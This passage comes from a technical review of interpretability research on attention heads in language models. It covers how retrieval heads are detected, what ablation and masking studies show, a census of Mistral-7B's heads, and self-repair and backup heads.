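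Removing the detected heads eliminated retrieval in OLMo-2, but removing all 58 detected heads from Qwen only lowered its accuracy at reciting passphrases from 1.00 to 0.58. Removing 58 random heads from Qwen did not change its accuracy.

Bayram's counts can also be used to check the earlier estimate of how KV sharing inflates the share of long-range heads. In one run, 51 query heads passed in Llama-3.1-8B, and they belonged to 35 of its 256 KV heads (14%). If they had been scattered independently, they would have belonged to about 47. In Qwen, where seven query heads share each KV head, 58 heads belonged to 27 of the 112 KV heads (24%), and independent scattering would again have given about 47. Retrieval heads therefore cluster more than the estimate assumed, perhaps because they concentrate in certain layers. In each model, only one group of query heads sharing a KV head consisted entirely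 of retrieval heads.

### Two detectors, two lists

Bayram's main detector uses only the position where the answer begins. A stricter one feeds the model the correct answer and measures each head's attention from the answer's tokens back to the needle. The two detectors' lists of heads had a Jaccard similarity of 0.22 in Qwen and 0.47 in OLMo-2. For lists of equal length, that means they shared about 36% of their heads in Qwen and 64% in OLMo-2. Two random lists of 59 heads in Qwen would share about 8%.

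Shorter lists can agree even less. *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025) compared its own top eight heads for ranking search results with the top eight from needle tests and the top eight QRHeads. In Llama-3.1-8B, its list shared no heads with the needle list and three with the QRHeads. In Mistral 7B, it shared two with each. Even two is far more than chance, since two random lists of eight from 1,024 heads would usually share none.

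Two detectors can produce different lists that both contain heads the model needs. Suppose ten heads each add one unit to the right answer's logit, and the model answers correctly only if the total is at least six. One detector finds heads 1 to 5 and the other finds heads 6 to 10. The lists share no heads, but removing the heads on either list leaves five units, so accuracy drops to zero. The lists could also cover different steps of one lookup, as with gather and aggregate heads.

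Bayram writes that the knockout "establishes sufficiency, not completeness". Removing the 87 heads is enough to stop OLMo-2 from retrieving the passphrase, but other heads may also be involved.

### The slow dimensions of a retrieval head

Another way to compare detectors is to damage only part of each head they find. Rotary position encoding rotates pairs of numbers in each query and key. In OLMo-2, the fastest pair completes a turn in about six tokens and the slowest in about 2.6 million.

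Chiang and Yogatama (2025) argued in *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads* that the fast dimensions are of little use over long distances. The distance to the answer varies from prompt to prompt, so a fast pair could end up at any angle and can't reliably raise the score of the right token. They gave three models a question and 20 documents, one of which contained the answer. They then masked dimensions in the heads that attended most from the question and answer to the documents. Each head has 128 dimensions.

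| Model | No masking | Fastest 32 masked | Slowest 32 masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1% | 53.4% | 15.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 56.7% | 56.9% | 36.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7% | 56.5% | 0.6% |

For Llama, the effect depended strongly on the answer's distance from the question. Masking the slowest 16 dimensions cut accuracy from 60.5% to 13.8% when the answer was in the first document, farthest from the question. When it was in the last document, accuracy rose slightly, from 48.6% to 52.0%. OLMo-2 showed a weaker version of this pattern. Qwen's accuracy fell to about 20% wherever the answer was, so its heads seem to depend on these dimensions at short range too.

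Bayram repeated the experiment on needle tests of 4,096 tokens and added controls. In OLMo-2's top 30 retrieval heads, zeroing the slowest dimensions had these effects on accuracy:

| Dimensions zeroed per head | Slowest | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.985 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.885 | 1.00 |
| 32 | 0.175 | 0.98 |
| 48 | 0.115 | 0.87 |
| 64 | 0.070 | 0.375 |

Zeroing the slowest 16 dimensions in other heads of the same layers left accuracy at 1.00. Zeroing them in the retrieval heads raised perplexity on ordinary text only from 2.17 to 2.19, so it did little general damage to the model. In Qwen, zeroing 16 dimensions lowered accuracy to 0.31 but also raised perplexity by about 10%, so the effect there is less specific to retrieval.

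Bayram concludes that retrieval depends on the dimensions that encode long-range position. But none of the slowest 16 dimensions in OLMo-2 rotates by as much as 3 degrees over 4,096 tokens, so they can hardly distinguish positions in these tests. Chiang and Yogatama's argument suggests a simpler explanation, which is that slow dimensions let a head match content at any distance because rotation barely changes them.

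The number of heads affected mattered as much as the number of dimensions. In Qwen2.5-14B, zeroing slow dimensions lowered accuracy by 0.045 when applied to 30 of the 101 detected heads, by 0.585 when applied to 51, and by 0.975 when applied to all 101. As in the example with ten heads, accuracy fell slightly at first and then steeply. A comparison that removes 30 heads from every model could therefore miss an effect in models with more detected heads.

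Bayram then applied the same damage to the top half of each detector's list. In Qwen2.5-7B, the two top halves shared only about a quarter of their heads. Damaging the main detector's heads still lowered accuracy by 0.925, and damaging the stricter detector's heads lowered it by 1.00, so both lists contained important heads.

Mistral's accuracy fell by 0.205 with the main detector and by 1.00 with the stricter one. Damaging the control heads, which were supposedly unimportant, also lowered its accuracy to 0.585 with the main detector, but not with the stricter one. The main detector had apparently left important heads among the controls. These are single runs, and an earlier run with the main detector gave 0.00 for the same control, so the exact numbers are unreliable.

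### Why heads in one layer aren't independent evidence

Bayram also asked whether retrieval heads have larger query weights than other heads. A standard test treats a model's 1,024 heads as independent observations, but heads in the same layer receive the same input and tend to be similar.

Suppose a model has two layers of ten heads, and every head has weights of size 10 in the first layer and 5 in the second. If eight retrieval heads are in the first layer and two are in the second, their weights average 9, while those of the remaining heads average 6. The difference of 3 comes entirely from which layers the heads are in.

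A layer-clustered permutation test avoids this mistake. It shuffles the "retrieval" labels among the heads within each layer and recalculates the difference, here 10,000 times. In the example, every shuffle gives a difference of 3 again, so the observed difference is not evidence about retrieval heads.

The choice of test changed the result for Llama-2. Its retrieval heads had larger query weights by 0.47 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.000007 in the standard test but 0.43 in the clustered test, which is no evidence of a difference. In OLMo-2, an effect of nearly the same size remained significant in the clustered test, with a p-value of 0.0001. Qwen's effect also remained significant, but its retrieval heads had smaller query weights. Both directions held for heads selected with the stricter detector. So there seems to be no general rule for recognising retrieval heads by the size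 of their query weights.

### Different tasks

Needle tests are artificial, and a head that matters for finding a passphrase may not matter for a real document. In *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues (2026) built eight fact-extraction tasks from American companies' annual reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission. In each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they ranked QRHeads separately for each task, removed the top ones, and measured accuracy on all eight tasks.

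Within a model, removing the heads found with one task also hurt performance on the others, which suggests that the tasks rely on a common set of heads.

Comparing heads across models is harder, because separately trained models have no common numbering. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) proposes five other ways to match components, including by what they do, when they develop in training and how they interact with the rest of the model. Anand and colleagues compared the effects of knocking out heads. They first tested whether the tasks whose heads did the most damage when knocked out were the same across models. After adjusting for the number of heads removed, one model's results explained only 2% to 15% of the variation in another's.

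The tasks that failed after a knockout were more consistent across models, with 18% to 59% of the variation explained. These tasks may simply be harder, so almost any damage makes them fail first. With only eight tasks, the lower figures could also be due to chance.

In *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, first released in 2024, Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2025) found that the overlap in heads between tasks depends on how similar the tasks are. They trained the attention heads of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on three tasks with texts of up to 32,000 tokens. The first task was to answer questions from a single paragraph, the second was to answer questions by combining three facts, and the third was to identify which two of ten documents supported a statement.

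They compared the heads' retrieval scores across tasks using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the scores are proportional and 0 when no head scores on both tasks. The similarity between the two question-answering tasks was 0.84 in Llama and 0.87 in Mistral. The similarity between those tasks and the citation task ranged from 0.44 to 0.74.

Zhao and colleagues scored each head on the citation task twice, once for copying the document's number and once for retrieving words from the supporting passage. The similarity between the two sets of scores was only 0.08 in Llama and 0.07 in Mistral. Changing the target affected the scores far more than changing the task did.

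Zhao and colleagues also found that a head can be identified as a retrieval head and still work poorly. After training on real three-fact questions, 129 of Llama's heads had a retrieval score above zero. Training on artificial lookups with random strings produced only 74 such heads, 82% of which were also among the 129. In the single-paragraph task, a Llama model trained on artificial lookups scored 0.48 F1 on real questions. Transplanting the outputs of 71 shared retrieval heads from a model trained on real questions raised F1 to 0.73, while transplanting 71 random heads raised it only to 0.50. Shared heads beat both alternatives in 11 of 17 such comparisons, so they weren't always the best choice.

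### When the heads form

Bayram ran the detector on 45 released intermediate versions of OLMo-2, from 84 billion to 3.9 trillion training tokens. The number of heads detected stayed near 100 until about 2 trillion tokens, then rose to between 300 and 449.

Bayram describes this as an abrupt, late onset of retrieval. But about 100 heads already passed at the first checkpoint, so the first retrieval heads must have formed earlier than the study could observe. The later counts are also hard to reconcile with the finished model, in which only 87 heads passed. Bayram doesn't explain the gap. A later stage of training may have reduced the number, or the detection settings may have differed. At one late checkpoint, only 112 heads passed. These results all come from one training run, so more runs are needed to confirm that the jump is a general feature of training.

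Later training on long texts seems to strengthen existing heads more than it creates new ones. This fits Wu and colleagues' finding that scores barely changed between Llama-2-7B and its long-context version. In *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B through 200 billion tokens of such training. Of the top 30 retrieval heads at the start, 24 were still in the top 30 after 20 billion tokens. Between each pair of later checkpoints, 28 or 29 stayed. Because they compared only neighbouring checkpoints, as few as 17 of the original 30 might remain at the end.

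In *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026), the number of heads above the threshold rose from 10 to 13 or 14 early in long-context training and then levelled off, but performance on RULER at 32,000 tokens kept improving. The later gains must come from something this count doesn't measure.

### Wider heads and smaller windows

The share of retrieval heads can also differ between models of the same size trained on the same data. Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026), in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, trained models of 0.6 billion parameters that differed only in how their full-attention layers were divided into heads, some with many narrow heads and others with a few wide ones. The table gives averages over three training runs.

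| Dimensions per head | Full-attention heads | Retrieval heads | Share | RULER score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 96 | 7.0 | 7% | 31.3 |
| 256 | 48 | 8.3 | 17% | 35.5 |
| 512 | 24 | 6.3 | 26% | 41.2 |

The number of retrieval heads hardly changed, as in the *DeCoRe* experiments, but their share nearly quadrupled because there were fewer heads in total, so a percentage alone is a poor way to compare models. Wider heads also seemed to improve retrieval, although RULER scores varied by several points between runs of the same design.

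The layers around a retrieval head can affect how soon it forms. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* trained small models that alternate full-attention layers with layers limited to a window of 128, 512 or 2,048 tokens. To find when retrieval heads began to learn, the researchers picked the strongest one at the end of a 4,000-step run and traced the training signal its query weights had received. With 2,048-token windows, the head received little signal until about step 1,500, much later than with smaller windows. Other heads in the 2,048-token model showed no such delay.

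The proposed explanation is that a large window already contains most of what the model needs to predict the next word, so the full-attention layers gain little by searching further back. To estimate how much useful information lies at each distance, the researchers measured how strongly Llama-3.1-8B's predictions responded to earlier tokens. The response was still substantial between 512 and 2,048 tokens back, but beyond that it was at a flat background level. A 2,048-token window therefore covers nearly all of the useful range, while a 128-token window leaves much of it to the full-attention layers.

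A form of window masking confirmed that the trained models relied mainly on their full-attention layers to use distant text. Limiting those layers to about 2,048 tokens sharply raised perplexity on words that depend on distant text. Limiting the other layers in the same way made little difference, even when they were recurrent and could in principle carry information from any distance.

After a short training run, the delay left models with large windows clearly worse on long texts, but the gap had mostly closed by 1,000 training tokens per parameter. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters and trained on long texts from the start, whereas developers usually train large models on short texts first, so the size of the delay in those models is unknown.

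## A census of every head in one model

Needle tests and lookup tasks show which heads a model needs for those tasks, but not what the same heads do in ordinary text. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (November 2026), Oskin recorded where all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B attend while the model reads novels. Nearly half of the heads attended more to distant words than to any other single target. But when Oskin tested whether distant attention helps predict the model's next token, a group of just 16 heads did better than every rule that ignored attention.

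### Twelve places for attention to go

The text came from four novels in Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain books. Oskin took 100 windows of 2,048 tokens, recorded each head's attention at 102,400 positions, and sorted that attention into twelve categories, called operations in the paper. Some categories depend only on how far back a token is, and others on what the token is. Attention to distant function words, such as articles and commas, falls outside the twelve.

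| Where the attention goes | Share of non-sink attention |
|---|---|
| The current token itself | 7.2% |
| The previous token | 8.1% |
| 2–8 tokens back | 18.1% |
| 9–16 tokens back | 6.4% |
| 17–64 tokens back | 12.7% |
| The token after the last occurrence of the current one (induction) | 1.7% |
| Induction matched on the model's internal state instead of the token | 1.7% |
| An earlier occurrence of the current token, or the token before it | 2.5% |
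| The matching quotation mark or bracket | 0.1% |
| The start of a sentence or paragraph | 2.5% |
| Numbers and formatting | 3.2% |
| Content words at least 65 tokens back | 18.4% |
| *Function words at least 65 tokens back* | 17.3% |

These shares leave out attention sinks, which Oskin defines broadly to include the marker at the start of the text, the first 64 tokens of each window, all line breaks, and any token that receives more than 5% of the window's attention. Sinks receive 60% of all attention, and 84% in layer 2. The 18.4% share that goes to distant content words is therefore about 7% of the model's total attention.

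There is some evidence that attending to sinks keeps a head inactive. In the two layers where Oskin tested this, spreading a head's sink attention evenly over the latest 64 tokens did more damage than zeroing the head. A quarter of the heads put at least 90% of their attention on sinks at more than a fifth of positions.

The broad definition can also discard attention that a head uses to read information. For example, Bick and colleagues' aggregate head reads multiple-choice options from line breaks. This probably matters little in novels but would be a serious problem in lists.

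### Most heads mix several operations

Distant content words were the largest category for 490 heads, or 48%. The previous token was largest for 214 heads, tokens 17–64 back for 208, and the current token for 69. Other categories were largest for the remaining 43 heads.

The median head gave 23% of its attention to its largest category, and Oskin classed 1,005 of the 1,024 heads as diffuse. Merging the local categories made the pattern clearer. After the merge, 191 heads attended almost entirely to nearby tokens, and another 674 divided their attention between nearby tokens and distant content and function words.

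Attention outside the sinks was also spread over many heads. It took 323 heads to account for half of it and 860 for 95%. The concentration is only moderate, since half would have taken 512 heads if every head had contributed equally. The share going to distant content words hardly changed with depth, at 18% to 19% in every group of layers.

The figure of 490 depends heavily on Oskin's categories, which divide nearby attention five ways but put distant content words in one group. A head with 15% of its attention in each of the five local categories and 20% on distant content words would be counted in the 490, even though three quarters of its attention is within 64 tokens.

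The distant category also covers far more tokens than any other. At the 1,500th token of a window, a head that spread its attention evenly would put about 95% of it at least 65 tokens back without selecting any particular token. Many of the 490 heads may therefore be computing a rough average of the earlier text.

### Sixteen heads that find a useful word

Oskin next asked whether knowing where heads attend helps predict what the model will write. The test starts with a fixed predictor based on the words of the text. It then adds a rule that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. If the current token is "the" and the chosen earlier "the" came before "sergeant", the rule predicts "sergeant". The score is the increase in the share of positions where the prediction matches Mistral's top choice.

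A group of 16 heads, which Oskin calls reader heads, worked best for choosing the earlier occurrence. Oskin selected them on half of the novels and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. Thirteen heads, all in layers 15 to 22, were in both selections. Two random sets of 16 heads would usually share none, so the selection was stable.

| How the rule chooses the earlier occurrence | Gain in the two tests (percentage points) |
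|---|---|
| Attention of the 16 reader heads | 1.56 and 1.60 |
| Combined attention of all 1,024 heads | 0.77 and 0.38 |
| The latest occurrence | 0.59 and 0.74 |
| The occurrence with the most frequent next token | 0.16 and 0.62 |
| A random occurrence | 0.30 and 0.49 |

Four more elaborate rules that used only the text, such as choosing the occurrence with the longest run of matching tokens before it, gained between 0.83 and 0.96 points. The reader heads added at least 0.90 points beyond the best of these, so their attention contains information that simple matching misses.

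The absolute gain is small, as expected in ordinary prose. An increase of 1.6 points is about 3,700 of the roughly 230,000 positions in each test.

Heads that attended most to other places did much worse. Those focused on the current token, the previous token or tokens 9–16 back added at most 0.08 points. Heads focused on tokens 17–64 back added less than 0.3 points, and those focused on distant function words added at most 0.14.

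Some of the reader heads' choices look like a search for the same scene or character. In one novel, the model had reached "said the", and the heads attended to the "the" in "said my convict to the sergeant", hundreds of tokens back. Oskin examined the cases where the heads predicted the model's choice correctly and the longest-match rule didn't. In about four out of five, the occurrence that the heads chose had no matching token before it. But when the heads disagree with a rule that favours long matches, they will tend to have chosen a short one, and Oskin didn't measure how common such occurrences are in general. The result shows that the heads use more than repeated text, but it doesn't show how they choose.

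These heads also respond to repetition. Oskin compared the attention a head gives to the token after a match with its average attention at the same distance. For one reader head in layer 18, the ratio was 21 when a single token matched and 176 when two did. All 13 heads in both selections gave more attention after a two-token match. Passkeys and other needles would therefore strongly activate these heads once copying had begun.

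Even so, copying may be a small part of what these heads do. Eight of the 13 gave at most 12% of their attention outside the sinks to repeats of the current token and the tokens that follow those repeats.

### Why 490 and 16 are answers to different questions

A head counts among the 490 because of where its attention goes, regardless of its effect on the model. The algebra for window masking showed that a head can attend mostly to distant tokens without depending on them. In the table of gains, choosing occurrences by the combined attention of all heads worked half as well as using the reader heads in one test, and a quarter as well in the other. Most heads' distant attention apparently does little to pick out the word that the model will write next.

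The test for a reader head is much stricter. The head has to attend to an earlier copy of the current token, and the token after that copy has to be the one the model predicts. A head that carries information about the topic, the tense or who is speaking could matter a great deal and still not count under this rule. In Oskin's search of all the heads, the 40 best predictors all worked by copying, but the only alternative in that search was predicting the token after the attended passage. Neither rule would count a head that influences the next word without pointing to it.

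Oskin also chose the number 16, so it isn't an estimate of how many heads retrieve distant information. It is 1.6% of the heads, compared with the 3% to 6% that passed Wu and colleagues' needle test.

Oskin equates the reader heads with the retrieval heads that Wu and colleagues found. This is plausible because both kinds copy, and attention to a needle in a much longer text peaked in layer 15, which is within the reader heads' range of layers. But Oskin compared only the layers and didn't check whether the heads were the same.

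Oskin also did not remove any reader head or restrict one to a local window. The heads' attention predicts what the model will write, but other heads could be supplying the same word.

The words counted as distant here are also much closer than in most other studies. When the reader heads beat the longest-match rule, the median distance to the chosen word was 72 tokens in one test and 127 in the other. DuoAttention's 256-token window would leave most of those words visible, so DuoAttention could classify a reader head as a streaming head.

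The census used 2,048-token windows, so it can't show which heads still work at 32,000 tokens, and success at 1,000 tokens doesn't guarantee success at that distance. In a separate experiment, Oskin hid a seven-digit code in a long text with three similar decoys, then asked Mistral-7B for it using a description that shared no content word with the hidden passage. The model was right 95% of the time at 1,000 tokens and 63% at 5,000, but in only 6 of 81 cases at 32,000. When the question used the exact word from the passage, the model was right in 72 of 81 cases at 32,000.

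### Heads with more than one job

The census sorts attention by its target, not heads by their function. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduced a tool for studying function more directly. It collects examples of a head's attention from a broad range of text and helps researchers trace which information in the model caused that attention. The Anthropic team used it to re-examine two heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that earlier studies had named after a single task.

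One was a line-width head. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) had studied how the model predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. They removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. To predict the next break, the model has to compute the width of the earlier lines and how much of the current one is full. The head helps by attending from one line break to a previous one.

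In broader text, Luger and colleagues found that the head also connects the parts of split years and long words. The model splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1". It also attends from "ability" to "interpret". The three behaviours covered most of the examples they saw. They formed separate clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs, so they are unlikely to be forms of a single behaviour.

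A description of even a simple behaviour can be incomplete. When Luger and colleagues tried different years in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. They hadn't noticed this limit in the examples.

The other head seemed to choose answers to multiple-choice questions. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) had traced this mechanism in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, using a question about the year World War II ended. The relevant heads attended to the option that the model had internally marked as correct and copied its letter. The researchers warned that their labels described what a head did on the prompt they studied, and that the head would probably do other things on other prompts.

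This answer-selection head also worked in sentiment classification and dialogue, where it attended to and copied content that the model had marked as relevant. In broader text, none of the examples that activated it most strongly were multiple-choice questions. Luger and colleagues think the head probably performs one general function, but they don't have a description of it precise enough to test on every example.

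Both outcomes had already appeared in GPT-2 Small. Studies of narrow tasks had found a head in that model that consistently made the right answer less likely. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) found that the head has a broader role in web text. When earlier layers predict a word that already appears in the context, the head makes that word less likely. For example, after "All's fair in love and", it lowers the probability of a second "love", which leaves more probability for "war". This role accounted for 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions.

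Most heads in GPT-2 Small seem to have several unrelated roles. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) broke the outputs of the model's attention layers into separate features and inspected the ten most closely tied to each of the 144 heads. They estimated that at least 90% of the heads have several such roles, though this figure is rough because it rests on human judgement of ten features per head.

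### What a label from one task can hide

A synthetic task can mislead when a head has several unrelated jobs, because it reveals only one of them. Someone who tested the line-width head only on fixed-width text would have no reason to suspect that it also handles years. As Kadem and Zheng point out, removing a head with several jobs disrupts all of them at once, so the damage shows that the head matters but not which job was responsible.

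A head that copies whatever the model has marked as relevant could score highly on a needle-in-a-haystack test, and people might then call it a long-range retrieval head. That label would be too narrow if the head copies words from the previous sentence just as often.

The reverse error, where a head looks local on passkeys but needs distant text in a conversation, does more harm to memory-saving methods. Averaging over many kinds of text would reduce this risk but still hide changes from one token to the next, like those reported in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*.

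The census doesn't rely on one task, but its categories don't match functions either. The line-width head's separate functions on years and split words would mostly both be counted as "previous token". The answer-selection head could copy relevant content from 10, 50 or 500 tokens back, so its single function would be spread over three categories. A head that looks diffuse in the census may therefore have only one function.

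The word a head attends to may also be a poor guide to the information it reads there. Luger and colleagues studied a third head, which tends to attend between places that don't belong together. In a passage about Zambia, 87% of the head's attention from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" went to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had written information about Zambia into that token. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to the "a" fell to 8%.

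This complicates Oskin's view that attention to distant function words is useless. Copying from those positions did little to predict the next token, but an article or a comma may hold information from elsewhere in the text that the copying rule can't detect.

Luger and colleagues say that heads which often attend over long distances have received less study, and they would like to see HeadVis applied to long contexts. In *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in June that HeadVis covered more than 36,000 heads in 37 models on Neuronpedia, a public site for exploring the insides of language models.

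## What the masking itself disturbs

Oskin's census shows where heads attend but not which ones the model depends on, so most of the experiments above mask or remove heads. Besides taking information away, these interventions put the model in a state that never occurred in training, and other parts of the network respond to the change. Either effect can make a head look more or less important than it is.

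### Gaps in the text

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, measured how much damage a mask does when it hides nothing useful. Each prompt contained one statement, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", surrounded by neutral filler (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence). At the end, the model had to give the code. In the masked version, later tokens could not attend to the filler, but it still counted towards each token's position, so the statement stayed as far from the question as before. The statement and the first tokens of the text remained visible.

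At 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B had an accuracy of 0.96 to 0.99 with the filler visible and 0.48 to 0.54 with it masked. Liu also compared both versions with a short prompt that had no filler. With random numbers as filler, the median loss was 0.004 nats higher than on the short prompt when the filler was visible and 1.20 nats higher when it was masked. The model sees nearly the same tokens in the short and masked prompts, and the main difference is the position numbers. The damage therefore seems to come from the long gap between positions, which is also Liu's explanation.

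Liu's mask applied to every head at once, so the disturbance from masking a single head is unknown. It may be close to zero, because the other heads still attend to the unmasked text. The disturbance also varies between models, and was only 0.1 to 0.4 nats in Qwen2.5-0.5B. A window mask leaves a similar gap between the sinks and the recent tokens, but DuoAttention restricted half of the KV heads and still retrieved needles from million-token texts. The problem is probably most serious in tests that restrict nearly all heads.

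Liu recommends a control with visible neutral text at the same positions. The choice of text matters, since 4,096 tokens of blank space lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on MMLU from 59.1% to 36.0%, while neutral text lowered it only to 57.5%. For a single head, a simple equivalent is to move the needle inside the local window and apply the same mask, which then hides only filler. If the mask raises the loss by 2.0 nats with a distant needle and by 0.4 nats with a nearby one, about 1.6 nats is a fairer estimate of the effect of hiding the needle from the head.

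A mask can also hide text that makes the model's answer worse. Liu replaced the filler with statements in the same form as the needle, and some of these statements gave the river a different code. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 0.02 nats on average without a rival code and 2.24 nats with at least one. Masking a head that attends to a distant rival could therefore improve the answer. If a rival lies inside the window, a masked head may copy it instead of returning nothing. DuoAttention's training texts may have this problem, because the model outputs ten passkeys in a row and the most recent ones are still in the window.

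### Two heads with the same job

Suppose two heads each add 3 to the right answer's logit, and a rival answer has a logit of 2.

| Heads working | Right answer's logit | Probability of right answer | Loss (nats) | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 6 | 0.98 | 0.02 | Right |
| One | 3 | 0.73 | 0.31 | Right |
| Neither | 0 | 0.12 | 2.13 | Wrong |

Removing either head alone doesn't change accuracy, so measuring accuracy after removing one head at a time would suggest that neither matters. Loss is a better measure because it rises by 0.29 nats when one head is removed. But these single removals still understate the pair's importance, since removing both heads raises the loss by 2.11 nats, more than three times the sum of the separate effects.

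Liu's data suggest that real models have this kind of slack. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until the average attention from eight selected heads to the statement fell to about 0.35, roughly half its value in a short prompt. If each head started at 0.70, masking one completely would lower the average only to 0.61, and masking four would lower it to 0.35. But Liu didn't intervene on these heads, so the threshold is only a correlation.

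### Backup heads and self-repair

In the example, each head behaves the same way when the other is removed. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found heads in GPT-2 Small that change their behavior when other heads are removed. The model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and three heads called name movers attend to that name and copy it. Removing all three reduced the difference between the two names' logits by only 5%, because other heads began to copy the name. The researchers identified eight of these as backup heads.

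They suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. *The Hydra Effect* found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, which showed that dropout isn't necessary for it. When the researchers replaced the output of a whole attention layer in the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

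Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads on ordinary text. They measured each head's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the right token's logit without passing through later layers. They then replaced the output and measured how much that logit dropped. If a head adds 0.5 directly but replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. They found this self-repair in several model families, mostly in later layers. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution.

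Some self-repair happens simply because the model divides the residual stream by its overall size before computing logits. Removing a head often shrinks the stream, so the division amplifies everything that remains. For example, if a head supplies 0.5 of the right token's logit of 10, removing it leaves 9.5. But if the stream also shrinks by 2%, the logit becomes 9.5 / 0.98, or about 9.7, and the drop looks like 0.3. Rushing and Nanda estimate, very roughly, that this rescaling offsets 30% of a head's direct effect. They recommend holding the divisor at its original value, or at least avoiding zero ablation, which changes the size of the stream most.

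It isn't clear how much self-repair matters for long-range heads. Rushing and Nanda mention that induction heads don't seem to benefit from it, though they didn't test this systematically. If so, tests of copying heads would be more reliable. But *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* found replacements when it disabled copying heads, although too few to preserve the correct answer.

### Compensation that was there all along

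A head can seem to have a backup when nothing has replaced it. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. In the name task, McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of self-repair to two heads that normally lower the probability of copied words.

This kind of opposition is common in intact models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, but not in GPT-2 or Phi, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer wrote. The average number of cancellations per token rose by about one for every 1,000 tokens of context, so the effect may be stronger in long-context tests than in short ones.

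Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general is the release of opposition already present. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true, and gradually weakened and then reversed the signal in one or two important neurons. Of the 81 components that these neurons could influence, 68 responded roughly linearly, and 52 of those pushed against the signal from the start. If the components had switched on only after a failure, their response should have stayed flat and then jumped. This is good evidence for one task and one answer token, but they did not test retrieval over long distances.

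In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the eight backup heads in the name task together added 0.57 to the margin between the names before the name movers were removed, and 1.68 afterwards. The paper calls the backups dormant, although they were already contributing before the removal. When Gong and colleagues held the backups at their original outputs, the margin fell by another 0.57, so the increase in their contribution helped preserve the answer.

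Their method for finding backup heads is useful whichever account is right. They measure the effect of removing a head twice, once with the main heads working and once with them removed, and rank heads by how much the effect grows. In the two-head example, the effect of removing the second head is 0.29 nats while the first head works and 1.81 nats once the first is removed. In GPT-2 Small, this measure ranked a known backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best measure taken only from the intact model.

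The results were weaker outside this task. In 12 tests covering four mechanisms, the ranking usually agreed with a direct measure of repair, but the average correlation was only 0.12. A search for long-range heads could still use the same design by window masking each candidate twice, once with the known retrieval heads intact and once with those heads masked. This would take about twice as many runs.

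### Causal Head Gating

Testing every combination of heads is impractical, since even ten heads have 1,023 non-empty combinations. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) instead fits a gate for every head at the same time. Each gate multiplies its head's output by a number between 0 and 1. Training keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts only the gates to make the correct answers to a task more likely.

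A gate near 1 is ambiguous, because the head may be useful or may make no difference. Nam and colleagues therefore continue training twice from the same starting point, once with a weak push towards 1 and once with a weak push towards 0.

| Role of the head | Gate when pushed towards 1 | Gate when pushed towards 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitating: helps the task | High | High |
| Interfering: harms the task | Low | Low |
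| Irrelevant: makes little difference | High | Low |

A head's irrelevance score is $G^+(1-G^-)$, where $G^+$ is the first gate and $G^-$ is the second. A head with $G^+ = 0.9$ and $G^- = 0.2$ scores 0.72.

When two heads do the same work, the push towards 0 may close only one of their gates, and chance may determine which. Nam and colleagues fitted the gates with ten random seeds. In Llama-3.1-8B, 68.5% of heads had a facilitation score of at least 0.5 on a syntax task with at least one seed, but only 1.4% did with all ten. For maths problems the figures were 75.0% and 25.3%. Many heads therefore seem useful only in some combinations, although some of the variation could come from gate training.

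These gates weaken a head's whole output, so they don't isolate the effect of distant context. Gates that mixed full and windowed attention, as in DuoAttention, would isolate it, but DuoAttention's loss doesn't distinguish helpful heads from harmful ones. Fitting such gates to the correct answers, with a push toward full attention and another toward windowed attention, could separate heads that help by reading distant context from heads whose distant reading hurts or makes no difference.

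### A fact that travels in steps

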